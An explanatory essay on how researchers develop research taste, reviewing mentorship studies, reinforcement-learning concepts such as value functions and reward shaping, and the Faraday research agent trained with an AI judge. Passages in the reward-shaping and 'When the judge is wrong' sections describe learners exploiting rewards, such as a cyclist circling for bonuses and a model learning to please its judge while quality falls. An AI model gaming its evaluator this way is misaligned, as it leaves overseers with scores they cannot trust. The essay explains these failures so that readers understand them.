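The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that many had trained under other laureates. This could be due to selection rather than teaching. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports that most of the laureates had been quite selective in choosing a mentor. Eminent scientists can also be selective about students, so the future laureates might have done equally well elsewhere. However, most of the pairs formed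 before either person had won the prize, so the mentor's Nobel fame can't have attracted those students.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to remove the effect of selection by matching mentors. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They formed groups of six mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year one of them won a scientific prize. If the mentors looked the same to applicants, they should have attracted equally able students. The researchers counted only students who graduated before the prize as students of a future winner.

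The future winners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as the other mentors' students. The ratio was 2.1 after Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that employers saw them as equally promising. The future winners' students had weaker records for about ten years, with 28 citations a year compared with 37, before they overtook the others.

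Ma and colleagues suggest that the mentors passed on tacit knowledge, including how to select problems, but they didn't measure it. Good applicants may instead have sought out these mentors, since they can notice that a professor asks unusually interesting questions even if the professor's record looks ordinary. The adjusted comparison holds the students' own citations constant, so it shows that students of future winners won more prizes than equally cited colleagues. Those students may have chosen better problems in a way that citations don't reflect, or their mentors may have been good at getting people nominated.

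The most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and coauthored a smaller share of their papers with them. This makes it less likely that they were simply continuing a famous person's project. If their mentors taught them to choose problems, they could apply that skill to new topics.

### Expulsions and sudden deaths

In 1933, the Nazi government began expelling Jewish and politically suspect professors from German universities. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsions to study what happens when students lose good teachers for reasons unrelated to their own ability. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts within two years. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost none.

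Waldinger followed 690 people who completed doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by its professors' citations before the expulsions, then compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in those that didn't. Each department served as its own baseline, so the effect couldn't come from Göttingen having always attracted better students.

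| Student outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a one-standard-deviation better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The effects are large, and this study deals with selection better than any other study of mentorship. Students didn't choose to lose their professors, though those who started after 1933 could have avoided the damaged departments. Equipment is also unlikely to explain the effects in mathematics.

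However, a student whose professor had fled to America lost a recommendation letter and an introduction to future employers as well as teaching. A student who then missed out on a university post had less time for research and would have been cited less even with perfect judgement. The study also measures the quality of a whole department rather than of one supervisor, although Times Higher Education reports that the students of highly cited professors suffered most.

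Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department mattered a great deal to doctoral students but made no difference to professors' productivity. If good departments helped mainly through money or prestige, we would expect the professors who stayed to suffer as well. The result makes more sense if good colleagues matter most to people who are still learning. But Waldinger points out that students have no professional network outside their university, so they may have needed the contacts more than the teaching.

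Professors depend on colleagues elsewhere. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

Azoulay and colleagues also tested why co-authors' output declined after a star scientist died. The decline was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's, so they probably lost a source of ideas. It was not steepest when the star was well connected to the main funding agency or central to the network of collaborators, as it should have been if stars had mainly helped by giving co-authors access to funding and collaborators.

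This design separates ideas from connections better than Waldinger's does, but it provides little evidence about teaching. Azoulay and colleagues warn that they measured the influence of one established laboratory on another, not mentorship. Former trainees of the dead scientists lost no more than other co-authors. They may have already learned what their mentor could teach, or the mentor may never have taught them anything special.

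Neither study measured whether people chose better projects. Doctoral programmes where new students spend time in several laboratories before choosing one could test this directly. They would assign the first placements at random and have students rank the same set of proposals before and after those placements. If students who had worked with the best supervisors improved more, selection and reputation couldn't explain the difference.

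### What newer studies add

The closest thing to a measurement of inherited strategic taste comes from Lin and colleagues. They describe how widely scientists explore by fitting

F ∝ N^β

where N is the number of papers someone has written and F is the number of fields those papers cover. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers brought about 65% more fields. For a specialised physicist with a β of 0.23, a doubling brought only 17% more.

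Among 87,840 scientists, students tended to resemble their supervisors in how widely they explored (β), though the resemblance was weaker for students who came later in the supervisor's career. We would expect this if the habit spreads through personal contact and busy senior professors have less time for each student. Selection could also explain it, since students with wide interests may seek out supervisors who share them, and a famous professor may attract applicants who care less about the match. Either way, sharing a supervisor's style of choosing projects doesn't make a student's choices good.

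Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, studied 239,931 mentor-student pairs in the biosciences. Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor published more in highly cited journals during training, but less afterward. More than a quarter of all the students published in such journals during training and then did not improve on that rate.

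The students who worked most closely with a mentor did not keep their advantage, which suggests that close work alone doesn't teach taste. Their results seem to have fallen because the mentor had been making the good choices and they now had to choose for themselves. But weaker students may also lean more on their mentors, and Zeng and colleagues don't present their results as causal.

More experienced mentors don't consistently produce better students either. In *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026), students of early-career supervisors received more citations. Students of mid- and late-career supervisors scored higher on disruptiveness, but only among the highest-scoring students. Senior supervisors may know more about which problems matter but have less time to explain it.

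Learning from several people may help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found that mathematicians and scientists in related fields did better with several doctoral supervisors than with one. When the supervisors came from different specialities, students were more likely both to succeed and to fail. But the study defined success as later supervising many doctoral students, which depends on much besides taste. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that their postdoctoral mentor mattered more than their doctoral supervisor. This fits the idea that people learn to choose projects when they start choosing their own, but postdoctoral mentors can also select people using a record that doctoral supervisors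 don't have when they choose students.

Together, these studies make it likely that good mentors and colleagues improve people's research, but the evidence that they improve strategic taste in particular is much weaker.

### Learning from other people's papers

The researcher in the ledger reads 1,000 papers closely, and each reports how someone else's project turned out. These papers give the researcher nearly 70 times as many outcomes as their own projects do, without the wait.

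Unfortunately, most published results are successes. Suppose two approaches to a problem have each produced 50 published papers. Research groups tried the first approach 100 times and the second 500 times, and never wrote up the failures. The first works half the time and the second a tenth of the time, but they look equally good in print.

To choose between approaches, a researcher needs the probability of success given approach A, which is

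P(success | A) = P(A | success) × P(success)/P(A)

Published papers show P(A | success), the share of successful attempts that used approach A, but not P(A), the share of all attempts that used it. Colleagues can help estimate P(A) because they know what people in their group tried and abandoned. Hearing at lunch that three people have already failed with a method may be more useful than reading another paper about its success.

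Papers do report some failures. A typical machine learning paper compares its new method with older ones that did worse, so a reader can learn which ideas work better than others. But authors have a reason to put more effort into tuning their own method than the older ones.

Some evidence suggests that a learner could gain a good deal of judgement from published results. Wen and colleagues trained a model on such results, and it learned to predict which of two ideas would work. Experts, who must have read many papers, did no better than chance. They had to judge quickly, but the comparison still suggests that people learn much less from the literature than they could, perhaps because they rarely predict a result and then check it.

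Papers also leave out how the work happened. Collins told Physics Today that most accounts of science describe a ship in a bottle after the masts are up and the glue has dried. A student who reads only finished papers could easily conclude that good researchers start with a clear plan and follow it. They would learn little about when to abandon a plan, which is a large part of taste.

### Who taught the mentors?

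Mentorship does not fully explain how researchers learn taste from so little feedback. Mentors can teach students taste that they would otherwise have to learn from a few dozen outcomes, but the mentors saw only a few dozen outcomes of their own, and so did the people who taught them.

A simple model shows how judgement might build up. Suppose each researcher learns g bits about how to choose projects from their own outcomes, and passes on a share ρ of everything they know to a student. If the mentor knows K bits, the student ends up with

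K′ = ρK + g

and over many generations the total levels off at g/(1 − ρ). Thirty outcomes provide at most 3.6 bits if 30% of them mislead. If each mentor passes on half of what they know, the line of mentors and students never gets beyond 7.2 bits, enough to tell about 150 rules apart. If each passes on 90%, it can reach 36 bits, but takes about 17 generations to get to the 30 bits that would single out one rule among a billion. At 20 years per generation, that is 340 years.

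Deep learning is far too young for this to explain its researchers' taste, but sharing between colleagues is much faster. Nine researchers with thirty different outcomes each have 270 between them, just above the minimum of 253 needed to find one rule among a billion. They would have to share their failures as honestly as their successes, and in practice they would need much more evidence than the minimum. But a field with thousands of researchers produces enough outcomes in a few years for people to learn a detailed skill, though no single researcher produces that many in a career.

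If researchers learn this way, the number of outcomes in the third step of the argument from the human case is too low, because a researcher's taste also depends on the outcomes of colleagues, mentors and strangers whose papers they read.

Collins came to hold an even stronger view of the community's role. According to Taber's review of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he thinks some tacit knowledge is located in society and individuals live off it like parasites. On this view, a researcher who left the field would gradually lose touch with what counts as a good problem, however much they had learned.

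Some historians of science give institutions much of the credit for preserving knowledge. *Institutions and the transmission of upper-tail human capital* (2026) traces 64 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics back through their teachers for up to 57 generations. About 84% of the lines lead to five Islamic and Byzantine scholars of the 12th and 13th centuries. This continuity doesn't show that those scholars' judgement was passed down, because records from that period name few teachers, so the lines of many ordinary mathematicians probably lead back to the same people.

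Books can also let people build on earlier work when no chain of teachers connects them to it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that records of teachers and students miss the translation movement of the 12th century, which spread learning through books and translators. Practical skills are much harder to pass on through writing, as the case of the TEA laser shows.

Inherited judgement can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* found that after 452 eminent life scientists died, their collaborators published less in their research areas, while people who had never worked with them published more. The newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. If a community is wrong about which problems are worthwhile, good mentoring will spread the mistake faster.

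The founders of a new field can't ask a mentor which of its problems are promising. The Canadians who built the first TEA laser went ahead by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle couldn't work. When rows of fins didn't work well as electrodes, they added trigger wires to make the electric field less even. The wires helped, but not for the reason the builders had expected. One scientist told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

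They could do without a mentor in this new area because they got quick and reliable feedback from the laser. They also had experience. One scientist compared the work to the "black art" of building radar transmitters, a skill that came from an older field. We hear about them because the advice they ignored was wrong. People who ignored good advice and spent years on a laser that could never work are much harder to find.

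Founders struggle more when nobody can tell whether an experiment has worked. In the early 1970s, Collins also visited physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and found that they couldn't agree on whether a working detector should detect anything. Repeating the experiment didn't settle this, because they disagreed about what counted as a proper repeat. They had to argue about each other's statistics and data handling until most of the field agreed, and the first detection that the others accepted was made in 2015.

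## How do researchers judge progress before the outcome is known?

Between meetings with a supervisor, a researcher has to judge whether a project is going well. A failed prediction or an explanation that needs too many exceptions is a sign of trouble, and if several fixes make no difference, the whole approach may not work. Curiosity also draws researchers to questions where they expect to learn something. These signals arrive within hours or days, so if they are reliable, they could supply much of the feedback that project outcomes don't.

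### Surprises in the laboratory

*How scientists think* describes a year that the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent observing four leading US molecular biology laboratories. He relied mainly on recordings of their weekly meetings, because the scientists often couldn't remember how they had developed an idea. Poor memory also makes credit assignment harder, since people can't trace a result to a decision they have forgotten.

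In four meetings of one laboratory, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted 22 results that matched predictions, 18 that were unexpected, and 30 from experiments where nobody had made a prediction. The group had almost ten exchanges about each unexpected result, compared with about one for each expected result. Ten of the unexpected results contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those led to new hypotheses.

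In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings in three such laboratories, covering 28 projects and 417 results. More than half of the results (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions. Because results were so hard to predict, the scientists could learn a lot from each experiment.

The scientists were slow to change their theories, though. At first they blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 surprises, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27 (12%). They followed up 154 with further experiments, and 84 recurred. They offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of those 84 (61%).

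Their suspicion was often reasonable, since 70 of the 154 surprises they followed up didn't recur. Interviews suggested that the scientists relied on their knowledge of how often methods go wrong. But they didn't follow up the other 69 surprises, and they still blamed the method for 33 of the 84 that recurred. Some of those 33 may have been missed discoveries, although a faulty method can also give the same wrong result twice. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes Dunbar as saying that people sometimes worked for a month and then discarded all their data because it didn't make sense.

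Dunbar also found that scientists tended to ignore an early surprise if it concerned only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention to early surprises that challenged a central belief of the field, and to any surprise late in a project.

Scientists therefore get plenty of signals from their own predictions and use them selectively. We can't tell from these observations whether better use of surprises leads to better projects, because Dunbar studied only eminent laboratories.

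### Beauty and top-down belief

Researchers judge some ideas before they have any data. When Patel asked Sutskever to describe research taste, he said he looks for beauty, simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain, all together. His example is the artificial neuron, because the brain has so many neurons that they probably matter, whereas its folds probably don't. The more of these qualities an idea has, the more he trusts it when experiments go against it.

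How long that trust should last depends on how often correct ideas fail their tests. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of an idea, and that a correct idea fails half of its tests because of bugs and bad settings, while a wrong idea fails 95% of them. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the idea is right by 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. The researcher's confidence falls to 83% after one failure, 71% after two, 57% after three and 41% after four. Someone who started at 50% would fall to 34% after one failure.

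Persisting through three failures can therefore be right, but only if the initial 90% confidence was justified. An overconfident researcher would persist just as long with a bad idea. The failures also have to be independent, so four runs of the same faulty code count as one failure.

Sutskever's record suggests that his sense of beauty is a good guide, but interviewers seldom ask about the taste of people whose equally strong beliefs turned out to be wrong. Other researchers' sense of beauty can be unreliable, as when mathematical complexity misled the experts in Wen and colleagues' test.

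### A project with five decisions

The technical counterpart of these judgements is the value function. The value of a situation s is the total reward a learner can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. If a project's only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ is 1, the value is the probability of success.

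Suppose the researcher with the stalled project submits a paper about it anyway, and the conference rejects it. The table lists five decisions along the way, with the researcher's estimate of the chance of success before and after each.

| Decision | Estimate before | Estimate after | Signal from the final result alone | Step-by-step signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the problem | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | 0 |
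| 2. Choose the method | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3. Test it on small models | 50% | 70% | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 4. Test it on larger models | 70% | 20% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5. Submit the paper anyway | 20% | 0% (rejected) | −0.5 | −0.2 |

A learner that uses only the final result subtracts its initial estimate (0.5) from that result (0) and gives all five decisions the same signal, −0.5. It becomes less likely to repeat any of them, including the sensible decision to test the method on larger models.

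Temporal-difference learning instead updates each estimate as soon as the next one is available:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Here Sₜ is the situation before decision t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward after that decision, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. In the project, each error is the change in the estimated chance of success from before a decision to after it. The five errors add up to −0.5, the difference between the result and the initial estimate. Most of that total comes from the decisions where the researcher's view changed. A learner can use each error to make the decision that led to it more or less likely.

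The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the method with a drive home. A driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes is stuck in traffic and expects it to take 50. The driver can correct the first estimate without waiting to get home. Sutton, who gave the first formal results about these methods, points out that learning to predict needs no special teacher, because later events provide the training examples.

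If α is 0.5, the researcher's estimate before decision 4 falls from 70% to 45%. The next time a method does slightly better on small models, the researcher will be less impressed. The researcher learns this useful lesson before any reviewer has read the paper.

However, the largest negative signal goes to decision 4, testing the method on larger models, which only revealed that the method didn't work. The real mistake was decision 2, choosing the method. The formula corrects this slowly because the negative signal moves back only one decision per project. If the same project kept failing in the same way, the signal for choosing the method would be +0.1 the second time, −0.025 the third and −0.14 the fourth. At two projects a year, four projects take two years, and real projects are never that alike.

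After a single failure, a person might work out that the gain on small models was noise, and so blame the method. Sutskever describes a similar shortcut for machines. Once a learner concludes that a direction is unpromising, it can penalise the decision to take that direction, even if that decision came a thousand steps earlier. To do this, it has to know which decision led to the dead end, and it can't work that out from the formula alone.

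The estimates also depend on earlier feedback. The drop from 70% to 20% is useful only if gains that vanish on larger models rarely return. A researcher can learn that from colleagues and experiments, but has seen too few finished projects to estimate equally well whether anyone will care about the work. A value function can make better use of the strategic feedback a researcher gets, but it doesn't provide more of it.

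Sutskever doesn't think value functions are the main reason people learn so well. He told Patel that a machine without a value function could do anything a machine with one could, "just more slowly", and that the more fundamental problem is how badly models generalise.

### Rewards for progress that leave the goal unchanged

Developers can also give a learner extra rewards for apparent progress, but doing so can change what the learner tries to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A researcher who got a bonus for every promising pilot result would have a similar incentive to keep starting projects without finishing them.

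Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that prevents this. They give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and require the added reward for moving from s to s′ to be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action taken. Any policy, or rule for choosing actions, that is best with these rewards is then also best without them, and the reverse. Unless we know more about the task, no other kind of added reward guarantees this.

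The added rewards lower the long-run value of every action available in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. When γ is 1, we can also see this by summing the added rewards along a path. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every ending has the same potential, usually zero, this total doesn't depend on what the learner does. The cyclist gains nothing by riding in a circle, because the penalties on the way out cancel the rewards on the way back.

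If the potential in the five-decision project is the researcher's estimated chance of success, the added rewards are 0, 0, +0.2, −0.5 and −0.2, the same as the temporal-difference errors in the table. A researcher who feels pleased when the estimate rises, and equally disappointed when it falls, therefore has no incentive to chase excitement for its own sake.

The guarantee covers what is best in the long run, not how quickly a learner finds it. A potential equal to the true value function leaves little to learn, while a misleading one can slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard methods, a learner with these added rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. In this setting, a fixed sense of progress is a kind of prior, and a learner that sees only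 a few dozen outcomes may never correct a wrong one.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards that lack this guarantee. That may work for robots because an engineer can see one going in circles and change the reward. It is harder to notice when a research project is making no progress.

### Emotion and the brain-injury evidence

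Sutskever believes that the human value function is extremely robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction. A teenager learning to drive immediately senses how badly they are driving, without a teacher scoring them. Sutskever suggests that emotions shape this sense, and work in so many situations because they are simple. He concedes that they can mislead people, as hunger does where food is abundant.

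As evidence, Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name the man, but the story closely resembles the case of one of the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients.

*Descartes' Error* (Damasio, 1994) describes an intelligent man with damage to part of his brain from a disease. His knowledge, memory, attention and language were intact, and he could still work through abstract logic, but he kept making mistakes in daily life, and his ability to experience feelings had changed markedly. Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* describes a patient called Elliot, who had a benign brain tumour removed and later lost much of his savings in bad investments.

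*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews the medical evidence, including the case of a patient known as EVR, apparently the same man. At 35, he had surgery for a tumour that left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. He then lost his job, went bankrupt in an unwise business and divorced. Yet he did as well as other people or better on nearly all standard tests of intelligence, language and attention.

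Psychologists developed the Iowa Gambling Task to find out what was wrong with such patients. People draw cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses them money. Two decks make a profit in the long run and two make a loss, but keeping an exact count is too hard. Healthy people gradually move to the good decks, and their skin starts to show a stress response before they draw from a bad one. Patients with this brain damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show the response.

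This looks much like a damaged value function. Damasio and a colleague later proposed that the area matters for emotions about what might happen, such as the prospect of losing money, but not for reactions to an actual loss. In reinforcement learning terms, such a patient would still receive rewards but could no longer predict them.

The claim that losing emotion caused the bad decisions has less support. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who are irritable and easily frustrated, so these patients haven't lost all emotion. One study found that patients felt much less negative emotion, but a later one found that they responded normally when researchers induced different moods. Findings on regret also conflict, possibly because some studies included patients with damage to a neighbouring area.

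The damage also makes it harder for patients to imagine the future and makes their preferences less consistent. For example, someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z may still choose Z over X. Either problem could lead to bad decisions even without a loss of feeling. Damage elsewhere in the front of the brain can also lower scores on the gambling task.

This evidence suggests that good decisions depend on an ability to assign value that ordinary intelligence tests miss. That fits the idea that a researcher can be excellent at mathematics and still choose projects badly, though none of these tasks involved research. The injuries happened in adulthood, so we can't tell from them whether the lost ability was inherited or learned. *The role of emotion in decision-making* (2004) also suggests that people sometimes judge mainly at a gut or emotional level, which goes further than this evidence allows.

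### Machine versions

AI developers have several ways to give a model feedback besides the final result.

| Method | How it works | Closest human signal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | A network estimates the final reward partway through a task | A sense of how the project is going |
| Process reward model | A model scores each step of a solution | Noticing that a step was wrong |
| Model as judge | A language model grades or compares pieces of work | A colleague's opinion |
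| Rubric | A judge scores the work on a list of criteria | A reviewer's checklist |
| Curiosity bonus | The learner earns rewards for results it failed to predict | Surprise |

In 2025, Sutskever told Patel that value functions didn't play a very prominent role in how developers trained models. Patel raised a difficulty from the DeepSeek-R1 paper. A model can reason in so many ways that it may be hard to learn what a half-finished attempt is worth. A model writing code may also start with a wrong idea and fix it later, so a bad step doesn't always lead to a bad result.

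Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He granted that learning a value function might be difficult, but expected developers to use value functions in the future if they weren't already. This is an experienced researcher's forecast, but he offered no experiment to support it.

The need for a value function also depends on the task. Attempting a mathematics problem takes little time and few resources, so a developer can let a model try millions of times and reward only correct answers. Research projects take more of both, which makes an early estimate much more useful but leaves fewer finished projects from which to learn it.

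Curiosity bonuses can fail in a different way, because a learner rewarded for every failed prediction may keep seeking out random noise, which it can never learn to predict. Rewarding the learner for improving its predictions avoids this, at least in principle. Scientists face the same problem, since nearly half of the surprising results that Fugelsang and colleagues saw scientists follow up did not recur. A researcher who chased every surprise would spend much of their time on bad batches and broken equipment.

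### Faraday

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used automatic judging to train a research agent called Faraday on 242 tasks from machine learning papers. In each task, Faraday receives a paper with one results figure removed and has to recreate the figure. It has an hour and a seventh of a GPU, so it usually has to design a smaller version of the original experiment. Faraday has 27 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and directs a much larger coding agent.

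For each task, an AI model writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. After Faraday's attempt, another model spends ten minutes examining the code and results, this time with the original figure. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five criteria:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
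- how well Faraday used its computing time
- whether it acted with scientific integrity

The average score is the reward. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same task, so it doesn't need a learned critic.

Late in training, Falck and colleagues also had the judge weight each turn by how much it contributed to the result. The weights redistribute the final signal without changing its total. Suppose such a judge gave the five decisions in the failed project weights of 0.5, 2.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying these by −0.5 gives the choice of method a signal of −1.25 and the other decisions signals between −0.25 and −0.5. The total is −2.5, the same as if all five had received −0.5.

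The judge knows how the attempt ended, so it can blame the method after one failure. But its weights are never negative, so every turn in a below-average attempt gets some of the blame, even the good ones. Unlike a value function, it also gives Faraday no help during the attempt.

Credit assignment made a large difference to training. When Falck and colleagues went back to treating all turns equally in a late version of Faraday, training collapsed after about 50 steps. They tested this from only one starting point and note that another group had negative results with a similar idea.

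The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. In one training task, the coding agent failed to train a network and tried to set its connections by hand instead. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network, which suggests some tactical taste.

However, the same judge had provided the rewards in training, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues asked human experts to rank attempts at ten tasks, chosen because the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed about them. The rubric judge and the experts put about 60% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.19). Two experts agreed on about 65% of pairs, and two runs of the judge agreed on about 83%.

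In another test, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 rankings, where about 14 would be expected by chance. Falck and colleagues used only attempts where the judge had already put Faraday well ahead, so the result doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday's work on average.

They also argue that Faraday has learned to value insights for their own sake, because its best result improves during an attempt even though it sees no scores. The evidence is weak because they examined the strongest of eight attempts on each of nine tasks, and the best result so far can never get worse, even if an agent tries things at random.

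Faraday was trained on about 53,000 graded attempts (659 steps, with ten tasks per step and eight attempts per task), so it is not an example of learning from a few dozen outcomes. Faraday's judge also had the original figure to check against. A new project has no such figure, and nobody knows whether the project is worth an hour of work.

### When the judge is wrong

A self-generated signal helps only if it tracks the real outcome, and learning from a flawed signal makes its errors matter more. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with true quality, both are normally distributed, and a learner keeps the best-scoring of eight attempts. On average, that attempt scores 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.43 above. If the learner keeps the best of 1,000, the figures are 3.24 and 0.97. Quality improves, but the judge's average overestimate of the winner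 grows from 0.99 to 2.27 standard deviations.

This assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge has a consistent weakness, such as a preference for confident writing, a learner can repeatedly exploit it, and scores may keep rising while quality falls. The cyclist that rode in circles exploited its rewards in the same way.

Falck and colleagues took precautions against this by hiding the rubric from Faraday, letting the judge rerun Faraday's code and making integrity one of the five criteria. They suggest that judging a whole attempt in hindsight gives a model a moving target, which is harder to exploit than a fixed test, but they say it remains to be seen whether this works at scale. If the judge has a consistent weakness, a model could still learn to exploit it, as it could with a fixed test.

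People can make the same mistake. A researcher who considers many ideas and pursues the most exciting one will tend to pick an idea they have overrated. This may partly explain why NeurIPS authors were so overoptimistic about their own papers.

### What keeps people honest?

Much of the correction in the laboratories Dunbar studied came from colleagues. At one meeting, a researcher studying HIV drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Dunbar saw such challenges in all four laboratories, and argues that they help because individuals find it hard to think of other explanations for their own data. Researchers in a good laboratory therefore rely partly on colleagues to judge their progress, a check they would lose if they worked alone.

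Repeated experiments also help. Fugelsang and colleagues tested this by asking 32 students to judge whether a red pill made people happy. The students first read a theory that made the effect seem plausible, implausible or neither, then saw 40 patients one at a time. Strong evidence raised their belief by 2.03 points more than weak evidence on a five-point scale when the theory made the effect plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it made the effect implausible. The students discounted evidence that contradicted what they had read.

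The students' bias shrank as they saw more patients. It was clear after 10, 20 and 30 patients, but no longer statistically significant after 40. With so few students, some bias may have remained. The students also had less reason to defend the theory than a scientist who had spent years on it.

Even so, the experiment suggests that people can correct a mistaken belief if they see enough relevant results. A researcher can see 40 experiment results in a month but needs about twenty years to see 40 project outcomes.

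## Do people learn quickly because of inherited priors or a better way of learning?

Since project outcomes alone can teach so little, researchers who learn unusually fast must be learning a lot from the rest of their work. They may bring better priors to it or have a better way of learning. Ilya Sutskever thinks it's the latter.

### The argument from recent skills

Sutskever made his case in a November 2025 interview with Patel. In steps, it runs:

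1. People learn new skills from much less data than AI models need, and what they learn is more reliable.
2. Inherited priors may explain this for old skills, such as seeing and walking.
3. People also learn recent skills well, such as mathematics and coding, and evolution can't have prepared them for those.
4. So people probably have a better general way of learning.
5. So someone could build a machine that learns the same way.

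Sutskever said evolution may have given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible". All our ancestors had to move around, so people may inherit an extremely strong prior for movement. He made the same case for vision, saying that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. But programming did not help our ancestors survive, so he concluded that if people learn reliably in such a new domain, they may "have just better machine learning, period".

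Sutskever also described two imaginary students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and later has the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models resemble the first student. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said some people just have "it". That answer doesn't settle much, because "it" could be a better way of learning, an inherited talent or ten years of solving other puzzles.

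Sutskever added a caveat to the last step, which is that human neurons may do more computing than we think. If that matters for learning, a machine that learns like a person would be harder to build. The extra computing could also explain part of the first step, because people may need fewer examples if they can process each one more thoroughly.

The third step is the weakest, because a skill can be recent even though the abilities behind it are old.

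### Old abilities in new skills

Written mathematics is only a few thousand years old, but infants and many animals can tell which of two groups of objects is larger without counting. Programmers spend much of their time working out what caused a fault, and people reasoned about causes long before computers existed. Children imitate competent adults, and curiosity leads them to try things nobody asked them to. A researcher deciding whether to drop a stalled project is somewhat like an animal deciding when to leave a patch where food is running out.

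*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older knowledge of how to see and move supports it. Sutskever himself allows for one inherited prior that would help with any subject, since he thinks evolution built emotions into the value function.

People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, and they dropped many notations that students couldn't learn. A recent skill can therefore suit the human brain well even though the brain had no time to adapt to it.

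It is hard to say how much of a programmer's ability comes from these sources. But if new skills depend heavily on old abilities, people should learn much more slowly on tasks where those abilities don't help.

### A game without familiar clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this with a simple platform game. Players had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, but nobody told them this. Dubey and colleagues made several versions that hid or changed familiar clues but kept the underlying structure and the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

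| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
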